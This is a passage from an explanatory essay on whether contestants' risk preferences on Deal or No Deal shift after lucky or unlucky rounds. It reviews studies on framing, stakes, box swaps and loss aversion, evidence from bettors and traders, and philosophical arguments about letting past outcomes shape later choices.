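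In *Does risk aversion vary with decision-frame?*, Mulino, Scheelings and colleagues (2009) used two rounds that only the Australian show has. In normal rounds, a contestant holds a gamble and can exchange it for a sure sum. In the "Chance" and "SuperCase" rounds, she has already accepted a sum and can exchange it for a gamble. Mulino and colleagues fitted a full planning model and found that the same contestants had different levels of risk aversion in the two kinds of round. In the companion analysis, Brooks, Faff and colleagues found that contestants were more cautious when they already had the money.

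This is evidence against the simplest version of fixed preferences, because under expected utility theory the way the show presents a choice should not matter. But it concerns framing rather than earlier luck. The finding is also disputed. According to Post and colleagues, de Roos and Sarafidis examined the same special rounds and found risk attitudes similar to those in the main game.

Andersen and colleagues considered a different kind of stable preference. They analysed 2,317 choices by 461 British contestants, who played for up to £250,000. In their model, a contestant weighs the possible prizes in the usual way but also cares about her chance of reaching an income threshold. They found that both considerations influenced choices. A contestant who badly wants £20,000 might refuse £15,000 even though she is cautious about most gambles.

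A threshold of €150,000 would fit Susanne's whole game, because every offer she refused was below it. A threshold of €10,000 would explain why Frank refused €6,000 in the last round, but not why he refused €75,000 earlier. To explain both refusals, his threshold would have had to fall during the game, much like a reference point that adjusts to bad luck.

In an earlier analysis of the British show, summarised by Post and colleagues, Andersen and colleagues fitted prospect theory with several plausible reference points and found no loss aversion. This counts against the mechanism in the 2008 model. However, they did not set out to test the effect of past luck, which might still affect choices in other ways.

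### Mistakes and the choice of theory

Real contestants do not follow any of these theories perfectly. Gee found that at least one in five of the 129 British contestants he studied made choices that no single level of risk aversion could explain. Since accepting an offer ends the game, these contestants must have refused one offer and later accepted another that should have appealed to them less. A supporter of fixed preferences has to treat such reversals as mistakes and explain how people make them.

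One approach assumes that every choice has the same small chance of being a mistake. Another assumes that mistakes are more likely when the two options are nearly equal in value. Post and colleagues used the second approach and adjusted it for the spread of outcomes. A third assumes that a contestant's preferences vary at random from one choice to the next.

Which theory fits better can depend on how a model treats contestants' errors, because a few surprising decisions can dominate the comparison under one assumption and count for little under another. In the 2008 model, Frank had a 28% chance of refusing his last offer under expected utility and a 76% chance under prospect theory, so his refusal favours prospect theory by a factor of 2.7. If each contestant instead had a 5% chance of choosing the option they liked less, his refusal would have a probability of 5% under expected utility and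 95% under prospect theory, and would favour prospect theory by a factor of 19.

Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2007), in *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, combined seven decision theories with five models of error and tested them on Italian and British data. The ranking of the theories depended on the error model. All seven fitted the data better when the size of the error varied with the choice or when preferences varied at random.

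Post and colleagues tried removing that adjustment, and the fit became worse in all three countries. That supports their error model, but their assumption that a contestant's errors are independent from one round to the next matters more to the case for fixed preferences. If Susanne was bolder than average, her departures from the model would all have gone in the same direction. The researchers corrected their standard errors for this possibility, which makes the significance tests more reliable. But the correction does not give each contestant her own level of risk aversion, so it cannot remove any bias from treating them all as the same person.

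## What separates the two accounts

Within one edition of the show, a contestant who has bad luck also ends up playing for less money. Two Dutch contestants who face the same remaining prizes must have eliminated the same prizes, though perhaps in a different order. The television data therefore contain almost no pairs of contestants who faced the same gamble after different luck. Comparing such pairs would show whether preferences change or stay fixed. Researchers have looked for them in versions of the game with different prizes and in other kinds of gambling.

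### Luck or stakes

Post and colleagues staged the game in a classroom at Erasmus University, with a popular lecturer as host, cameras on the player and an audience of students shouting advice. Forty students played one version and forty others played a second, all for real money. In both versions, each student played through one of the first 40 Dutch episodes, with the same cases and offers scaled down. The researchers divided the sums by 10,000 in the first version and by 1,000 in the second, so only the money differed. The average prize was about €40 in the first and €400 in the second, and the top prizes were €500 and €5,000.

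The tenfold increase in stakes had no visible effect. Students stopped in round 6.9 on average in both versions, compared with round 5.2 on Dutch television. The best offer they refused averaged 82.4% of the average remaining prize in the small-stake version and 82.5% in the large-stake one. Luck during the game mattered much more, at least for losers, who accepted 3% of offers in the small-stake version, compared with 21% for neutral players and 19% for winners.

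Small stakes alone do not make people risk seeking. Students playing for about €40 were clearly risk averse on average, while Dutch contestants with thousands of euros left were often indifferent to risk or risk seeking. The expected utility model fits the small-stake choices only with strange estimates: a student's initial wealth is €11, and she would accept €36 instead of a 50% chance of winning €1,000. The large-stake choices require roughly the same utility curve stretched by a factor of ten, so a single curve for both groups fits significantly worse. The prospect theory estimates barely changed between the small-stake and large-stake versions.

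With only 40 games in each version, a modest effect of stakes could have gone unnoticed. If stopping rounds varied about as much as they do on television, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be roughly two-thirds of a round in either direction.

Fixed preferences are also compatible with the equal stopping rounds. If a contestant ignores her savings and has the constant relative risk aversion that Korsos and Polson assumed, multiplying every prize by ten changes none of her choices. But then lower stakes also give losers no reason to be bolder. A defender of fixed preferences therefore cannot easily use the stakes to explain why losers gamble and also explain why the two classrooms behaved alike.

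Korsos and Polson's explanation for the final refusals, that contestants enjoy playing on, has a similar problem. Suppose another round in front of a cheering class is worth €5 to a student. That is an eighth of the average prize in the small-stake version but little more than 1% in the large-stake version, so the small-stake students should have played longer. They did not, which suggests that any enjoyment was either slight or grew with the prizes.

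Baltussen, Post and van den Assem made the same comparison with television contestants. They collected about 6,400 choices by more than 1,100 people in ten editions, including a large-stake and a small-stake edition from each of three countries. They then estimated how the tendency to accept an offer changes with the average remaining prize, controlling for the generosity of the offer and the risk of playing another round. A higher coefficient in the table means acceptance rises more steeply as the average prize grows.

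| Edition | Average initial prize | Effect per €100,000 | Effect relative to initial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, large | €396,000 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Netherlands, small | €31,600 | 2.18 | 0.69 |
| Belgium, large | €86,000 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Belgium, small | €11,500 | 5.51 | 0.63 |
| Australia, large | €92,900 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Australia, small | €11,500 | 2.98 | 0.34 |

An extra €100,000 matters about 14 times as much in the small Dutch edition as in the large one. When the researchers measured prizes against the average at the start of the game, most of the difference disappeared. Across all ten editions, relative stakes predicted choices much better than absolute stakes, although absolute stakes still had a small independent effect.

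All the coefficients are positive, so contestants accept offers more readily when their prizes are above the starting average than when they are below it. This fits the boldness of losers but gives little support to the house-money effect, which should make the luckiest contestants less willing to accept. Willingness to accept rises more slowly at high stakes, so winners may be a little bolder than a straight line would predict.

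These results rule out the simplest alternative, that losers gamble because a few thousand euros is a small sum. They leave open whether a contestant compares her prizes with the board she started from or with hopes that shifted during the game. They also do not eliminate selection effects, since bold players stay in longer than cautious ones in a classroom too. An experiment could address both problems by opening the early cases without making any offers, then leaving everyone with the same two prizes and the same offer. Some players would have come down from a €400 board and others up from a €40 one, and nobody would have had an earlier chance to leave.

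### Swapping one closed box for another

The prospect theory model in the 2008 study includes loss aversion, and some editions of the show offer a way to test for it. In France, Italy and Britain, the banker sometimes invites a contestant to exchange her box for another closed one. Each remaining prize is equally likely to be in either box, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to prefer either.

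A person who already counts the contents of her own box as hers should see the matter differently. If €10 and €10,000 remain, the swap will gain her €9,990 or lose her €9,990 with equal probability. With the value function from the 2008 model, the exchange is worth

½(9,990)^*k* − ½*λ*(9,990)^*k*

which is negative whenever *λ* is above 1. She should always keep her box.

Many contestants swapped. *Loss Aversion?* (Blavatskyy and Pogrebna, 2006) found that 46% of contestants on the Italian show violated loss aversion in this sense. *Endowment Effects?* (Blavatskyy and Pogrebna, 2009) added French and British contestants and found that 73% of contestants in France, 47% in Italy and 43% in Britain accepted at least one exchange. The French figure is high partly because French contestants received more invitations to swap. Someone who tossed a coin each time would accept at least one of two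 invitations 75% of the time.

The first invitation gives a fairer comparison. Across the three countries, 86 of 204 contestants (42%) accepted it. That is about 2.2 standard errors below half, which fits the weak endowment effect Blavatskyy and Pogrebna reported in the later version. Some contestants may be attached to their boxes while most are indifferent.

The test depends on Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's assumption that the reference point includes the unknown prize in the contestant's own box. They defended this partly by noting that 90% of Italians who swapped did not open their old box immediately, which may indicate that they still felt it was theirs. In the 2008 model, however, the reference point is a sum of money that depends on the offer and on past changes in the average prize. A swap changes neither the possible prizes nor their probabilities, so a contestant with that kind of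 reference point is indifferent to swapping, however loss averse she is.

The boldness of losers does not depend on loss aversion either. When Frank's reference point is €10,000, every outcome of his last choice is at or below it. The loss-aversion parameter *λ* then multiplies the values of the offer and the gamble equally, so it cancels out. His certainty equivalent of about €7,400 comes entirely from *k*, the curvature of the value function.

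The exchange decisions therefore provide little evidence about path dependence. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna found that contestants who had lost the large prizes were no more or less likely to swap than others, but one would expect this because swapping leaves the risk unchanged. A more direct test would be to refit the 2008 model with *λ* fixed at 1. If the model still predicted the losers' refusals, researchers could drop loss aversion from that part of the explanation.

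### Bettors, gamblers and traders

Losses seem to have the opposite effect at the racetrack. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* examined successive bets by individual horse-race bettors, who placed riskier bets after gains, mostly with money they had won, and safer bets after losses. They also liked to break even, but often tried to do so with less risky bets, so wanting to recover a loss does not necessarily make a person risk seeking.

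Unlike a bad round on the show, a lost race settles the bet. Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that this distinction explains much of the conflict in earlier research. People took less risk after a realized loss, when money had changed hands, and more risk after a paper loss of the same size. Every loss in *Deal or No Deal* is a paper loss, so on this theory unlucky contestants should take more risk even if unlucky racegoers do not.

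In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated his main experiment with 203 participants. Each could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third throw, the experimenters paid one group what they had and let the other group's balance run on. The fourth stake showed how the payout affected risk-taking.

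Among participants who had lost, those whose losses stayed on paper staked 16 cents more than those whose losses were final. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents found in the original study.

Merkle and colleagues confirmed that people became more careful after a realized loss, but not that they became bolder after a paper loss, which is the result that matters most for the show. The result for gains was clearer, with participants staking 22 cents more when their winnings remained on paper than when they had received them. The distinction between paper and realized outcomes had no significant effect in two further experiments, with 304 participants in total, where the odds were even or favoured frequent small wins over rare large ones.

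Those limits are relevant to Frank's case. In the early rounds, a few huge prizes among many small ones give an unlucky contestant some hope of recovery, much like the one lucky number on the die. But Frank's last gamble was an even chance that could not recover his earlier loss, and the experiments give little reason to expect loss chasing in that position.

Other studies also find that the type of gamble matters. In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019), participants tended to choose lotteries with a small chance of a large loss. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the outcomes were realized or on paper. *Windfall Gains and House Money* distinguished winnings from money that people had been given, such as a fee for taking part. Windfalls reliably made people more tolerant of risk, while the house-money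 effect was much less common and seemed to need skewed lotteries or many rounds. *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2020) used casino records and found that gamblers took less risk on later visits after comparatively large realized losses, but did not change their behavior after small ones.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *More skill, less bias?*, Lambrecht (2023) studied two-player online poker matches with entry fees of $3.50 or $60. For each of the 200 most frequent players in each of three versions of the game, he tested whether being ahead or behind affected when the player stopped for the day or took a break of at least an hour. Between 74% and 85% showed no clear pattern. About 15% of players in the low-stakes groups and 6.5% in the high-stakes group were more likely to keep playing when behind, while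 between 6.5% and 11% were more likely to keep playing when ahead.

The chasers were more skilled than the players who showed no clear pattern, and earned more overall. But they won about one percentage point fewer of their matches when they were behind, which roughly halved their expected profits after the site's fees. Lambrecht measured whether people kept playing, which is only an indirect sign of their attitude to risk. Still, if contestants on the show differ as much as these players do, a minority of strong chasers could produce the low acceptance rate among losers even if most people's preferences stayed fixed.

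The best evidence against fixed preferences comes from comparing what people do with what they had planned. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, used records from an online brokerage with about 190,000 traders. The brokerage required traders to state, when they opened a position, the loss and the gain at which they would close it. Most set a loss limit smaller than their target gain. But once they were losing, they moved the limit to allow a larger loss, and once they were winning, they sold before reaching their target.

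Market news might have given the traders good reasons to change their minds, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,621 participants and a series of fair, even-odds gambles. The odds never changed, so participants learned nothing about the next gamble from earlier ones. When participants had to set binding limits in advance, more than 80% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and 7% planned the opposite. Participants who could decide as they went along were significantly more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

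Selection cannot easily explain a reversal between plans and choices, because the experimenters assigned the conditions and the traders' records follow the same people. The results therefore support the idea that paper losses make people bolder. They go against the house-money effect, since participants tended to stop when they were ahead. To apply the method to the show, researchers would have to ask contestants before the game which offers they would accept after various runs of luck, then compare their answers with what they did.

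### Whether the past should count

Even if losing a large prize does make a contestant more willing to gamble, whether she is making a mistake is a separate question. One view, which philosophers and economists call consequentialism in this context, is that she should consider only what can still happen. No choice of hers can bring back the prizes in the cases already opened.

Expected utility theory satisfies this requirement automatically. If *p* is the probability of opening the €500,000 case next, the value of a plan made beforehand is

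*p* × (expected utility after losing the prize) + (1 − *p*) × (expected utility otherwise).

Only the first part depends on what she does after the loss, so her best choice is whatever makes that part largest, regardless of *p* and of what would have happened if she had kept the prize. She therefore has no reason to depart from her plan when the loss comes.

Peter Hammond argued the converse in 1988, that people who care only about consequences and choose consistently at every stage of a decision must follow the independence axiom, the central principle of expected utility theory. Someone whose preferences violate the axiom must therefore give up one of the two conditions. If she considers only future consequences, she may later abandon her plans, and other people can exploit such reversals.

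Mark Machina replied in 1989 that a person with such preferences should let earlier events affect later choices. As Heimer and colleagues summarise his argument, he regarded inconsistency over time as undesirable and proposed this as a way to avoid it. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Her daughter wins the toss, but her son points out that their mother still prefers a toss to handing the treat over. If only the future counted, she would have to keep tossing. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance, because the risk he bore is still relevant to her decision even though it is over.

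Much of the example's appeal comes from fairness, which is not at issue for a contestant playing alone. Machina's general point does not depend on fairness. If someone's original preferences were over the whole game, including the prizes she might have won, she may need to remember the prizes she lost in order to carry out the plan she originally preferred. Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with his theory of resolute choice, in which a person keeps to her plan even though she would choose differently if she were facing the remaining options for the first time.

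Both arguments justify using the past to keep to a plan, but neither defends every effect of past luck. The traders and participants whom Heimer and colleagues studied strayed from their plans in response to losses. More people accepted the first gamble when they could bind themselves to their limits, which suggests that some foresaw the problem and wanted protection from it. A further experiment supported treating the original plans as the better guide to what participants wanted, and by that standard chasing losses left them worse off.

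Contestants have time before the show to consider what they would do in various situations. Frank may have decided in advance to play to the end if he lost the large prizes, in which case Machina's argument could justify his refusal of €6,000. But he may instead have intended to take any reasonable offer and changed his mind after the €500,000 disappeared, in which case the argument could not justify the refusal.
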